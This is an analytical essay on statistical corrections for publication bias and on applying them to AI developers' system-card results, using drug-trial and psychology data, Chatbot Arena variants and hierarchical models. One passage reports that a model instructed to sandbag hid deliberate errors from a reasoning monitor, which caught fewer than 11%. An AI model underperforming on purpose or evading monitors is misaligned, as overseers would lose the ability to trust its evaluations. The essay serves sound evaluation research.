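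A human uplift trial tests the null hypothesis that an AI model makes no difference to how well people perform a task, such as planning a laboratory procedure. Researchers randomly assign people to attempt the task either with the model or with only the internet. Suppose that 20 of 50 people succeed with the model and 10 of 50 succeed without it. The difference is 20 percentage points with a standard error of 8.9, and the p-value is 0.025. This is in the middle of the significant range (0 to 0.05), so it adds almost no evidence to a p-curve analysis, although the trial itself is evidence of uplift.

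P-curve's assumption about which results get published is plausible if the trials appear in an academic journal that prefers significant uplift. A developer that wants to stay below a framework threshold would rather publish nonsignificant results. Suppose a developer runs 20 uplift trials with 50% power and publishes all of the nonsignificant results but only a quarter of the significant ones. On average, readers see ten nonsignificant results, which p-curve discards, and two or three significant ones. If the developer chose which significant results to publish at random, their p-values still have the right distribution, but two or three are too few to show it. If it hid the strongest uplifts first, the remaining p-values cluster near 0.05, and p-curve would suggest that the uplift isn't real.

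Research papers on attacks and defences fit the assumptions better. A paper that proposes a new jailbreak, an attack that gets around a model's safeguards, usually compares it with an older one. The null hypothesis is that the two attacks work equally well, and reviewers and authors probably favour papers in which the new attack wins. But if they accept any improvement, significant or not, the cutoff is zero difference instead of a p-value of 0.05. The distribution of significant p-values would still be informative, but the analyst would discard usable results that show an improvement without reaching significance.

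A p-curve also requires correct p-values, which are difficult to calculate when an evaluation runs each request several times. If an analyst treats ten runs of each request as independent, the standard error can be about a third of what it should be. Two equally safe models would then appear significantly different in about 51% of comparisons, and about 76% of those significant p-values would be below 0.01. A p-curve of such comparisons would wrongly show strong evidence of real differences.

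An analyst must also choose one p-value from each study, because p-curve assumes the p-values are independent. An uplift trial might measure whether people finished the task, how many steps they completed and how long they took, which gives three p-values for the same participants. Morey and Davis-Stober cite research by Montoya, Kershaw and Jurgens (2024) showing that even arbitrary choices of this kind affect the result. The choice of studies matters as well. In the dispute over "power posing", the claim that expansive postures change people's behaviour and hormones, Simmons and Simonsohn ran p-curve on 34 studies and judged that the evidence was lacking. Cuddy, Schultz and Fosse then ran it on 55 studies, including those 34, and found clear evidential value.

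## Do these corrections recover the truth where it is known?

Checking a correction requires knowing what the complete results would show. Drug regulation sometimes makes this possible. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must report all its Phase II and III trials, which test whether the drug works, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but it has more freedom over what appears in journals. AI developers also run their own tests and decide which to publish, so company-run drug trials are the closest parallel to system cards.

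### Antidepressant trials

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and four colleagues, compared FDA files with journal articles for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals published three of those as such and 11 in a way that made them look positive, and did not publish the remaining 22. Of the 51 published trials, 48 therefore looked positive.

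The study measured each drug's benefit as a standardised mean difference, the gap between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. The average was 0.31 in the FDA files and 0.41 in the journals, so the journal figure was about a third too high.

These counts allow a direct calculation of the relative publication probability ω, which can only be estimated from published results alone. If a trial counts as published whenever it reached a journal, 14 of the 36 unfavourable trials were published, and ω is 0.40. If it counts only when the journal reported the unfavourable result as unfavourable, three were, and ω is 0.09. The 11 trials that count only under the first definition are a problem for every selection model, because these models assume that a result is either hidden or published unchanged.

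A year later, *Novel methods to deal with publication biases* (Moreno, Sutton and colleagues, 2009) corrected the journal data without using the FDA's results, then compared the corrected estimates with those results. Its regression method came close to the FDA average, closer than trim-and-fill. Shakil and Schimmack's *Using the R-index to detect questionable research practices in SSRI studies* gives the regression method's corrected figure as 0.29. Mavridis and Salanti's *Exploring and accounting for publication bias in mental health* tried several methods on the 50 published trials in its data and on the FDA's full set, where a good correction should change almost nothing.

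| Method | Journal data only (95% interval) | Full FDA set (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.41 (0.37 to 0.45) | 0.31 (0.27 to 0.35) |
| Trim-and-fill | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.40) | 0.29 |
| Copas model | 0.35 (0.31 to 0.39) | 0.28 (0.22 to 0.34) |
| Regression on the standard error | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.06 to 0.34) |
| Regression on its square (Moreno and colleagues) | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.35) | not given |

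Trim-and-fill removed half of the bias, and the Copas model removed slightly more. For the Copas model, Mavridis and Salanti asked nine psychiatrists how likely a trial was to be published. The average answers were 35–45% for a trial with 40 patients per group and 75–85% for one with 400. These answers made the correction possible, but the corrected estimate of 0.35 therefore depends on nine people's guesses.

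The two regressions resemble PET and PEESE and differ only in whether they use the standard error or its square, but the first gives an estimate of 0.13 and the second gives 0.29. The PET-PEESE rule would have chosen the second, which is more accurate here, because the first regression's interval excludes zero. But an analyst who had stopped at the first regression would have reported an interval of 0.03 to 0.24, which is as clearly too low to include the true average as the uncorrected interval is too high.

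In the last column, every method lowered the average even though it was not too high. Trim-and-fill and the Copas model lowered it by 0.02 or 0.03, but the regression lowered it by 0.11, about as much as the bias it was meant to remove.

Shakil and Schimmack also tried a much simpler approach, averaging only the 14 published trials with at least 225 patients, which gave 0.34. This is a rough check, because they chose the cut-off by maximising an index that Schimmack promotes and read the data off published graphs, but it suggests that the large trials were the least distorted.

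### Twelve drugs, one at a time

The corrections above pooled all 12 drugs. A doctor choosing between two of them would want a corrected figure for each, which is much harder to get. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the effect in the FDA data was lower than the published one for all 12 drugs, by 10% to 41%. Yet none of the 12 funnel plots of published trials looked lopsided, because the 51 published trials averaged only about four per drug, too few to show a pattern.

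For two of the drugs, fluoxetine and a slow-release form of paroxetine, every trial was published, but the FDA's effects were still 10% and 11% lower than the published ones. All of that gap came from how the articles reported the results. Moreno and colleagues think one cause was a switch from analysing all the patients assigned to a treatment to analysing only those who followed the trial's plan. A correction for missing studies cannot be expected to fix this, although in the pooled data the regression happened to come close to the right figure.

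When there are few trials per drug, analysts can assume that companies made similar publication decisions for similar drugs. Moreno, Sutton and colleagues (2011), in *Adjusting for publication biases across similar interventions performed well*, estimated the bias jointly from a group of related meta-analyses, used that estimate to correct each one, and judged that the results compared well with the FDA data. An analyst could do the same with several system cards from one developer, if its publication habits were stable.

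*Contour enhanced funnel plots for meta-analysis* (Palmer, Peters and colleagues, 2009) repeats the cautions in Moreno's 2009 paper, which tested the corrections on one data set from industry-funded drug trials and assumed that the FDA's data were unbiased. The methods were also built for measures of benefit. With side effects, a company has a reason to hide significant results instead of nonsignificant ones, and it is unclear how well the same corrections would work. Most safety results in a system card are more like side effects than benefits in this respect.

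### The newer drugs

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update under the same title, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013, with 30 trials and 13,747 patients. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were published openly as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the update's count. Six were never published. The remaining two were published only in a joint article, which used a different method for handling dropouts and reported a significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's main results for those two trials, the effect was 0.10 and not significant.

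The journals' average was 0.29 and the FDA's 0.24, so the inflation had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. An ω estimated from the older drugs would therefore have corrected too much for the newer ones. Turner and colleagues attribute the drop to new registration laws and a change in culture, but they allow that lawsuits and bad publicity might have had the same effect without the laws.

The gap also depends on which doses the analyst counts. When Turner and colleagues included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the gap disappeared, with both averages at 0.33. But the FDA approves doses that did well in trials, so this version leaves out many of the failures. Similarly, an auditor who checks a developer's published scores only for the settings in which the model was released might find nothing wrong, because the developer chose those settings after seeing their scores.

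### Psychology's large replications

In psychology, which has no regulator with a full set of files, corrections can be checked against large replications, in which many laboratories run the same experiment to a preregistered plan and publish whatever they find. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2019), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, found 15 topics that had both a meta-analysis and such a replication. The two effects differed significantly in 12 of the 15, and those from the meta-analyses were almost three times as large on average. Kvarven and colleagues tried trim-and-fill, PET-PEESE and a three-parameter selection model (the simplest weight-function model), and concluded that none of them substantially improved the results.

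František Bartoš, Maximilian Maier and colleagues later ran these and other methods on the same 15 pairs. The replications averaged 0.16. The last column below gives the root-mean-square difference between a method's estimate and the replication result on the same topic.

| Method | Average estimate | Share of the gap closed | Typical error on one topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction (random effects) | 0.42 | none | 0.30 |
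| Trim-and-fill | 0.38 | a sixth | 0.26 |
| Three-parameter selection model | 0.36 | a quarter | 0.25 |
| PET-PEESE | 0.21 | four fifths | 0.26 |

PET-PEESE does no better than trim-and-fill in the last column, though it looks clearly best in the earlier ones. It corrected some topics far too much and others too little, and these errors largely cancelled in the average. They would not cancel for someone correcting a single meta-analysis or system card.

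The replications are a less certain standard than the FDA's files. Each one tests a particular version of an experiment, while the matching meta-analysis averages over many versions, some of which may really have larger effects. Part of the gap between the two estimates could therefore come from real differences between versions, and a correction that closed it completely might overcorrect. The FDA comparison avoids this problem because both sets of results describe the same trials.

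### Simulations

In a simulation, the researcher sets the true effect, so the right answer is known, but also sets the rule for what gets published. Norma Terrin and colleagues tested trim-and-fill this way in 2003. When studies had different true effects, the method often corrected for bias that didn't exist. This happened when a few precise studies lay far from the average, and when researchers had planned smaller studies for larger expected effects. A selection model did better, though its fitting algorithm sometimes failed to settle on an answer.

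In *Assessment of regression-based methods to adjust for publication bias*, Moreno, Sutton and colleagues (2009) simulated trials with yes-or-no outcomes, with and without heterogeneity and publication bias. Several of the regression methods outperformed trim-and-fill, so Moreno's team applied one of them to the antidepressant data the same year.

Blakeley McShane, Ulf Böckenholt and Karsten Hansen compared selection methods in 2016. When all studies shared one true effect and only significant results were published, p-curve and the closely related p-uniform estimated the effect size reasonably well, but Hedges's original 1984 model did better. When true effects differed and some nonsignificant results were published, p-curve and p-uniform did poorly, while later versions of Hedges's model that allow for both conditions did well.

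A simple case shows the size of the error. Suppose that true effects average zero with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.2, that every study has a standard error of 0.2, and that only significant positive results are published. The published results then average 0.52. A method that assumes one true effect corrects this only to about 0.3 because, under that assumption, results this large imply a large common effect. Adding thousands of studies would narrow the confidence interval around 0.3 without moving it towards zero.

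In 2019 Evan Carter and colleagues ran the widest of these comparisons, testing seven methods on simulated literatures designed to resemble psychology. They varied the true effect, the heterogeneity, the strength of selection, the amount of p-hacking and the number of studies (10 to 100). No method was best in every condition. When selection was strong, the ordinary average and trim-and-fill regularly found effects that did not exist. When true effects varied, p-curve and p-uniform overestimated them. PET-PEESE was less distorted by selection but was imprecise and could miss real effects. Carter's team advised analysts to run several methods and trust those that do well in the conditions most likely to apply. Analysts have to judge those conditions using evidence other than the published results, where heterogeneity, selection and p-hacking can produce similar patterns.

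### Averaging over models

Bartoš, Maier and colleagues avoided choosing one method by using robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which fits many models and weights each by how well it predicts the data. The later version has 36 models. Half assume a real effect and half assume none. Within each half, some models allow heterogeneity and some don't, and each combination is paired with nine assumptions about publication bias: no bias, six step functions, PET and PEESE.

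The invented example from the first section, with 50 published attack success rates averaging 22.4%, shows how the weights work with only two models. One has no selection and gives 22.4%. The other has a step at 30% and gives 30.0%. If the published results follow their expected pattern exactly, they are about 23 times as probable under the best-fitting selection model as under the model without selection. A standard approximation penalises the selection model's extra unknown, ω, by dividing this ratio by the square root of the number of results, about 7, which leaves odds of 3.2 to 1. Starting from even odds, the selection model gets a weight of 76%, and the averaged estimate is 28.2%. With ten published results in the same pattern, it gets only 37%, and the estimate is about 25%. When data are scarce, the estimate stays close to the one implied by the analyst's starting odds.

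On the 15 psychology topics, the first version of the method, which used only step functions, gave an average effect of 0.33. The version with PET and PEESE gave 0.19, closing nine tenths of the gap. Its typical error on a single topic was 0.16, compared with about 0.25 for the methods in the table above. These are the best results of any method on that test, but they come from only 15 topics in one field. An error of 0.16 is also as large as the average effect in the replications, so even the best method could not reliably tell a real effect from none on a single topic.

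### When the corrections worked

The antidepressant data suited the corrections unusually well. The roughly 50 published trials varied in size. They all compared one class of drug with placebo for the same illness, which limits how far their true effects could differ, and companies had an obvious reason to prefer results that showed a significant benefit. Even so, the corrected estimates ran from 0.13 to 0.36, a range wider than any single method's confidence interval. Each interval accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that the method's assumptions are wrong.

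The bias that was plain in 50 trials was invisible in four, and with few studies an averaged model also depends more on its starting assumptions. But adding studies does not remove the errors that heterogeneity causes. In the simulations, heterogeneity made trim-and-fill correct data that were already complete and made p-curve overestimate the effect. In the zero-effect calculation above, more data only made the wrong answer look more precise.

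Most of these methods either assume which results are missing or require the analyst to specify them, so knowing the direction of selection helps. None of the tests against real data included a case where results were hidden in both directions. For a system card, an analyst should therefore treat a close match like Moreno's 0.29 as a favourable case. McShane's group, like Carter's, recommended using the corrections mainly for sensitivity analysis rather than to produce a single corrected number.

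## Which assumptions fail for system-card results?

System cards are much less uniform than the antidepressant trials, and they strain six assumptions that the corrections share: the results come from one population, they are independent, their standard errors are known, there are enough of them, publication depends on the result, and publication is the only source of bias. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's September 2026 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* show how far each assumption holds.

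### Results from one population

Treating results as draws from one population requires a common scale, and the raw scores on the AI research tasks in the Opus 5 card don't share one. Anthropic reports a 449-fold speed-up of a piece of code, a forecasting error of 5.68 (lower is better) and an 80.9% pass rate on writing a compiler. These can't be meaningfully averaged. But Anthropic also equates a 300-fold speed-up, an error below 5.3 and a 90% pass rate each with 40 hours of human work, so Opus 5 is past the 40-hour mark on the first task and short of it on the other two. An analyst can combine the tasks on that scale, though only crudely.

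Converting scores does not help when two developers use the same name for different things. Anthropic and OpenAI both test how well a monitor can follow a model's written reasoning, but *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that Anthropic defines and measures concepts such as legibility differently from OpenAI. Pooling their scores is invalid because the average would not measure any single property.

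The assumption that all scores come from one population fails when models improve between releases, but an analyst can correct for this. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic reports scores of 45% for Sonnet 5, 47% for Opus 4.8, 56% for Mythos 5 and 59% for Opus 5. An analyst who kept the assumption would get a mean of 52% and take Opus 5's score to be partly luck. Letting the mean vary by model, as Vevea and Hedges's version of the weight-function model allows, avoids this error. The scores should then come from one card, because OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and data sets change, so figures from older cards are generally not comparable with new ones.

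### Independent results

In one Opus 5 evaluation, the model had to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would assemble correctly. Anthropic ran the evaluation under five conditions, with eight attempts each, on the same 1,000 sequences. A model that does well under one condition will probably do well under the others, so the five averages contain less information than results from five separate evaluations would.

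Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction to this problem. If results come in groups of m, and any two in a group have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is larger than it would be for independent results by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five conditions and a correlation of 0.8, for example, the factor is 4.2, so the five results are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Ignoring the correlation would make the confidence interval about half as wide as it should be. Kaur adds that an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, each based on the reply to the last, has run only one trial.

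Analysts can mostly correct for dependence between results, and some of it is harmless. All the results in one card come from the same model, but this isn't a problem if the analyst is estimating that model's average, because the average is what the results have in common. Shared questions are a bigger problem for comparisons across developers. If the virology questions suit language models, every developer's score on them will be high for the same reason, and ten such scores would be little more informative about general virology skill than two.

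### Known standard errors

In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials, and none reported with the correlation between trials. In the spring 2025 reports that Reed and colleagues examined, all three developers gave a score for a version of the virology test, but only Google gave a labelled confidence interval.

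The 2026 cards are better in places. OpenAI reports 95% intervals for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and Anthropic reports one for its index of general capability. The reporting of biology scores is worse. The text gives no intervals beside OpenAI's first three biology scores for Astra or Anthropic's four for Opus 5 on tasks with known pathogens. Four of these seven scores come with the number of questions or pathogens, and Anthropic refers readers to earlier cards for the other three.

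The number of questions is enough to calculate the largest standard error a score could have if the questions are independent. For OpenAI's three tests, it gives:

| Test | Questions | Score | Largest standard error | Score if refusals count as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 55.8% | 2.8 | 63.1% | 31% |
| Fixing laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 108 | 41.4% | 4.7 | 45.4% | 54% |
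| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 63.3% | 6.2 | 90.0% | 80% |

OpenAI counts Astra as below the threshold on the second test. With refusals counted as correct, a 95% interval for its score could run from 36% to 55%, which includes the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain because it is the 80th-percentile score among 19 scientists, so it depends on roughly the fourth-best score.

When an evaluation runs the same request several times, the standard error also depends on ρ, the correlation between those runs. Anthropic ran each of 61 malicious coding requests ten times. If ρ were 0.5, Kaur's factor would give a standard error of 3.0 points, compared with 1.3 if the runs were independent. Anthropic could calculate the actual ρ from data it already has.

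A result of zero causes a different problem. All 200 prompt-injection attempts against Opus 4.6 failed, so the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, and the result would get infinite weight in an average. Modeling the counts directly with a binomial distribution avoids this. Zero successes in 200 independent attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 1.5%.

The effect of wrong standard errors depends on the correction method. They do little harm in a weight-function model with its step at a fixed score when true rates vary widely. If the analyst halves every standard error, for example, the estimate of τ rises enough to keep the total spread the same. Funnel plots, PET-PEESE and the Copas model infer selection from the standard errors, so they fail when those values are wrong or missing.

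### Enough results

Biological risk is among the hazards that developers test most. Anthropic lists five biology evaluations for Opus 5, and OpenAI lists ten for Astra, two of which it is retiring. That makes 15 results from two leading developers, and both cards cover the virology test and the assembly of viral shells. The number can also fall over time, since an earlier Anthropic card gave biological results under ten headings.

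Human uplift trials, which measure the danger more directly, are much scarcer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found one among seven developers, an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Anthropic has published others since, including one on creative biology in February 2026. *Section 2*, a reader's notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial in which plans written with that model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for plans written with Opus 4.6. Because these few trials all come from one company, they could not show how companies differ even if they had all used the same measure.

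With 50 published results, the invented example gave a 95% interval for ω of about 0.09 to 0.7. Fifteen results with the same pattern would give roughly 0.04 to 1.6, which includes 1, the value for no selection. The Copas model also has trouble with few results. In one set of simulations in *Using clinical trial registries to inform Copas selection model for publication bias* (2020), the correction moved the average estimate only from −0.320 to −0.291 with 15 trials in total, but from −0.304 to −0.220 with 100.

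A single card has too little data on a single hazard to estimate ω. The analyst can instead fix ω at several values and report the range of resulting estimates, or borrow information from other cards.

### Selection that depends on the result

Neither developer's chemical risk assessment rests on much chemical testing. Anthropic did no dedicated red-teaming (attempts by experts to elicit harmful help) on chemical weapons with Opus 5. OpenAI prioritizes biology because the potential harm is more severe, and uses its biology results as indicators for both hazards. Those reasons don't depend on how a model scored, so the omission doesn't bias an average of the biology results. But it leaves too little chemical data to estimate chemical risk directly, and an analyst who fills the gap with biology scores is assuming that the two capabilities rise together.

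Anthropic ran no uplift trial on Opus 5 because it judged from published results that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5. Those results were the automated scores and small experiments in which each model planned a protein-design campaign. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while one run of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs and another produced none. Statisticians call such a gap "missing at random", which means that the available data explain why the result is missing. An analyst who includes those data in the statistical model can ignore how the gap arose. This holds only if Anthropic had no private evidence about how a trial would turn out.

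Developers also drop tests that have become too easy, which is selecting directly on the result. Anthropic's table of research tasks leaves out most of those with a maximum score because they no longer separate recent models, and OpenAI has retired two prompt-injection tests for the same reason. Dropping tests at their ceiling makes a model look less capable if they measure capability and less safe if they measure safety. For example, if a card reports four capability scores that average 60% and omits six that are all 95% or higher, the average of all ten is at least 81%.

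This gap can be corrected because the developer states its rule for omitting tests. In the likelihood, each omitted test contributes the probability that the model scores at or above the ceiling. A similar term could cover Anthropic's internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research. Anthropic publishes few of these, for competitive reasons, but states that they show no sustained doubling of the pace of research.

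When nobody states the rule for which results get published, the analyst has to guess it, and a wrong guess can lead to serious errors. *Copas' method is sensitive to different mechanisms of publication bias* reports that the Copas model seemed to fail completely when selection acted directly on standardised effects, particularly when true effects varied. Duan and colleagues concede that analysts can rarely tell from the observed data which mechanism is the real one.

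### Publication as the only source of bias

Suppose that every evaluation of a model understates its capability by the same amount, b. Each result is then

result = θ + b + true deviation + sampling error

θ and b appear only as a sum, so the published results contain no information that could separate them. A selection model that works perfectly will return θ + b. This failure is fatal to any correction used alone.

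OpenAI's table of scores shows how large b can be. Because Astra refuses some biology questions, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts refusals as correct answers. This raises the average of the three tests from 53.5% to 66.2%, a difference of 12.7 points, which is larger than the 7.6 points of selection bias in the invented example. On the test of tacit knowledge, counting refusals as correct moves Astra from well below OpenAI's threshold to well above it. Readers can put bounds on b here because OpenAI publishes both scores. The effects of other weaknesses in how evaluators draw out a model's abilities are not bounded in this way, and OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on what the model can do.

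A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. Because Astra was following instructions, these tests are not evidence that it has sandbagged in an ordinary evaluation, but they imply that a b of about −16 points could go unnoticed.

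Contamination, where test questions leak into training data, inflates capability scores. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that Astra can solve, without writing out any reasoning, mathematics problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It noted that contamination may have inflated the estimate. A published score can also be wrong. OpenAI misconfigured Astra's evaluation on HealthBench, a medical test, and revised the results 19 days after publishing the system card.

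The way developers build safety tests also biases comparisons between models. OpenAI built its main set of challenging prompts around cases that its existing models handled badly. If two equally safe models each fail an independent random 10% of prompts, and the developer builds its test from the older model's failures, the older model will fail the whole test and the newer one about 10% of it. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its jailbreak results, calling earlier models' lower refusal rates "expected" because the prompts were designed to defeat those models.

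Measuring b requires evidence outside the published scores. Kaur recommends a positive control, in which evaluators run the same procedure on a model known to have the capability and record how often they find it. If they find it only half the time, failing to find it in a new model is weak evidence that the model lacks it. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such reference models, but almost none report how often their evaluations detect the capability.

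### A hierarchical model

A hierarchical model has a separate term for each level at which results can differ. For system cards the levels are the developer, the model and the evaluation, and for one hazard the score of model m on evaluation e is

score = μ + D + λt + M + E + R + b + sampling error

where t is the model's release date. Proportions go in as log odds. D, M, E and R each follow a bell curve around zero, and the data determine how wide each curve is.

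| Parameter | What it describes | Data it needs | State of the data in the two 2026 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ | Average for the hazard | Scores on a common scale | Scales differ; human baselines exist for some tests |
| D | Difference between developers | Tests that several developers run in the same format | Two subjects in common in biology |
| λ | Improvement over time | Several dated models on the same test | Available for some tests |
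| M | A model's departure from its developer's trend | Several evaluations of each model | Available |
| E | Difficulty of an evaluation | Several models on each evaluation | Available within a developer |
| R | Variation in a model's strengths from test to test | Many models crossed with many evaluations | Thin |
| Sampling error, ρ | Noise, and correlation between repeated runs | Numbers of items and runs; results by item | Item counts for some tests |
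| ω | Relative publication probability | A list of the evaluations run, or reruns by outsiders | Missing |
| b | Weak elicitation, contamination, recognition of tests | Positive controls, refusal-adjusted scores, unseen questions | Refusal-adjusted scores from OpenAI |

The publication part works as in the weight-function model, except that the analyst calculates the average chance of publication from the expected score for each AI model on each evaluation. The analyst therefore no longer mistakes progress between releases or differences in difficulty between evaluations for selective publication.

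ω should vary from card to card. Staufer and colleagues scored four documents from Google DeepMind on their thoroughness, and the averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.44 on a scale of 0 to 2, so a developer's reporting habits aren't constant. The model can let each card's ω vary around a general average, which allows a card with few results to borrow from the others. Suppose that the average ω is 0.5 and that 15 results from one card suggest 0.25. If the natural logarithm of ω typically differs between cards by 0.5, the combined estimate is about 0.43. Most of the correction for that card then comes from other companies' behaviour. With only a few developers, the data would barely determine the 0.5 either, and the analyst would have to assume it.

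The statistical model's evaluation level needs consistent names for evaluations. Reuel and colleagues classify every score by benchmark family, composite, benchmark, subset and scoring rule. For instance, a claimed GPT-5 score of 99.4% on the mathematics benchmark MATH is actually for a 500-question version reported by the firm Artificial Analysis. But 96.5% of the results in Reuel and colleagues' database lack at least one basic setting needed to rerun them, so the statistical model could not separate differences in settings from differences in ability.

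### Direct applications so far

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a Hedges or Copas model fitted to system-card results. The nearest attempt, Howe's, applied Heckman's model to scores in research papers but could not determine the correlation. Kaur's framework calculates how much a clean result can prove, given the number of trials, but does not model which results developers publish.

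Anthropic's index of general capability, adapted from an index by the research group Epoch AI, is the closest thing in a system card to the hierarchical model. It uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare models evaluated on different benchmarks. Opus 5 scores 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) from 40 benchmarks, and Mythos 5 scores 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) from 67.

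Anthropic gets the intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. This measures how much the score would change if benchmarks were missing by chance, which assumes that ω is 1. If a developer left benchmarks out because of their scores, the interval would not widen to account for that. An index like this would be a good place to try a publication term, and because a developer knows which benchmarks it ran, it could replace the estimated ω with a count.

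## Can a score picked from hidden trials be corrected?

A developer can test several versions of a model on a single benchmark and publish only the best score, a practice known as best-of-k selection. Several groups have built corrections for this, but researchers have not yet corrected AI scores for the omission of whole evaluations.

### The winner's curse

The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, because it probably reflects good luck as well as ability. This bias is called the "winner's curse", a term from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

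Suppose that k variants of a model all have the same true score θ. Each measured score has a standard error σ, and the errors of any two variants have correlation ρ. Each error then has two independent parts. A shared part, of typical size σ√ρ, raises or lowers all the variants together, so it has no effect on which one wins, and it averages zero. Each variant also has an error of its own, of typical size σ√(1 − ρ), and the winner is the variant for which this is largest. Therefore

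expected best score = θ + σ√(1 − ρ) κₖ

where κₖ is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50, so most of the inflation comes from the first few tries.

On a benchmark of 500 items that the variants answer correctly half the time, σ is 2.24 points. The best of 27 equally good variants scores about 4.5 points too high if their errors are independent, and about 1.4 points too high if they correlate at 0.9. Variants of one model usually have correlated errors, because they share most of their training and tend to fail on the same questions.

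In practice, some variants are better than others. Hu and Tang (2026) give the formula for this case in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. If true scores vary with standard deviation s and the independent part of the error has standard deviation e, the winner's measured score beats the family's average by κₖ√(s² + e²). A share s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real, and the rest is luck. With s = 2 points, e = 2.24 and 27 variants averaging 50%, the winner scores 56.0% and its true score is 52.7%. A reader who gets the winning variant should therefore subtract 3.3 points. If the developer releases an ordinary variant instead of the one it advertised, the reader should subtract all 6 points.

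Best-of-k selection can be written as a selection model. If errors are independent, the chance of publishing a result y is F(y)ᵏ⁻¹, the probability that the other k − 1 results are all lower. This weight rises smoothly with y instead of in steps, and its only unknown is k. But k can't be estimated from one published score, so correcting the score requires the developer to disclose k or the analyst to assume a value.

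### Meta's 27 variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documents how large k can be on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between two scores determines how often one model beats the other. A 17-point lead corresponds to winning about 52% of votes, and a 100-point lead to about 64%.

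Singh's team sampled these contests from January to March 2025 and found 27 unreleased variants from Meta in the month before it launched Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's image leaderboard. Google had ten unreleased variants. Arena published a score only for the version that a provider chose to release, which was not necessarily the one customers could use.

Singh and colleagues could not see the hidden scores, so they submitted their own models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other companies' models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They also simulated a family of variants and found that the best score rises with the number tested. They report a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants in the body of the paper, but about 100 points for ten in the summary.

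Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread of the normal distribution from which the simulation drew scores, and that this spread determined the result. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It also said that the identical models' scores agreed within their margins of error, and that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed.

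The two sides mostly disagree about what counts as inflation. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, simulated identical submissions, so its gain consists entirely of luck. With 3,000 votes on evenly matched contests, the standard error of a score is about 6 points, and the formula gives a gain of 14 points for the best of 50, close to Arena's 11. Singh's team let the variants' true skill differ. Gaining 50 points from 20 variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than voting noise could produce with 3,000 votes. Most of that gain would be real skill on the leaderboard, and Arena argues that helping providers find their best model is a good thing. Singh and colleagues consider it unfair to rivals who could submit only one model. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Arena runs the leaderboard and most of the lead researchers on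 Singh's team work at Cohere, which competes on it.

The identical copies' scores differed by 17 points, which is about 1.1 times the standard error of the gap. Identical models would differ by at least that much by chance about a quarter of the time. Arena is right that the gap is noise, but a provider that publishes the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise.

Arena also said that the bias disappears as users cast new votes. It promised that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. If Arena pools old and new votes, an 11-point inflation from 3,000 old votes would still be 6.6 points after 2,000 new ones. Discarding the old votes would remove it at once. Most benchmarks have a fixed set of questions and collect no new votes, so the inflation in their scores does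 not shrink over time.

### How many hidden variants a claim survives

Yang and Chen's method for fixed benchmarks builds on Rosenthal's 1979 file-drawer number, which is the number of unpublished studies averaging zero that would make a combined result nonsignificant. Suppose ten published studies each have a result two standard errors above zero. Their combined result is their sum, 20, divided by √10, or 6.3 standard errors. Adding X unpublished studies that average zero leaves the sum at 20 but changes the divisor to √(10 + X). The combined result remains significant with 137 hidden studies but falls below the 1.645 threshold with 138.

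This number is too high if journals hide unfavourable results. When there is no real effect and only significant positive results are published, the hidden results average −0.11 standard errors, so 59 of them are enough.

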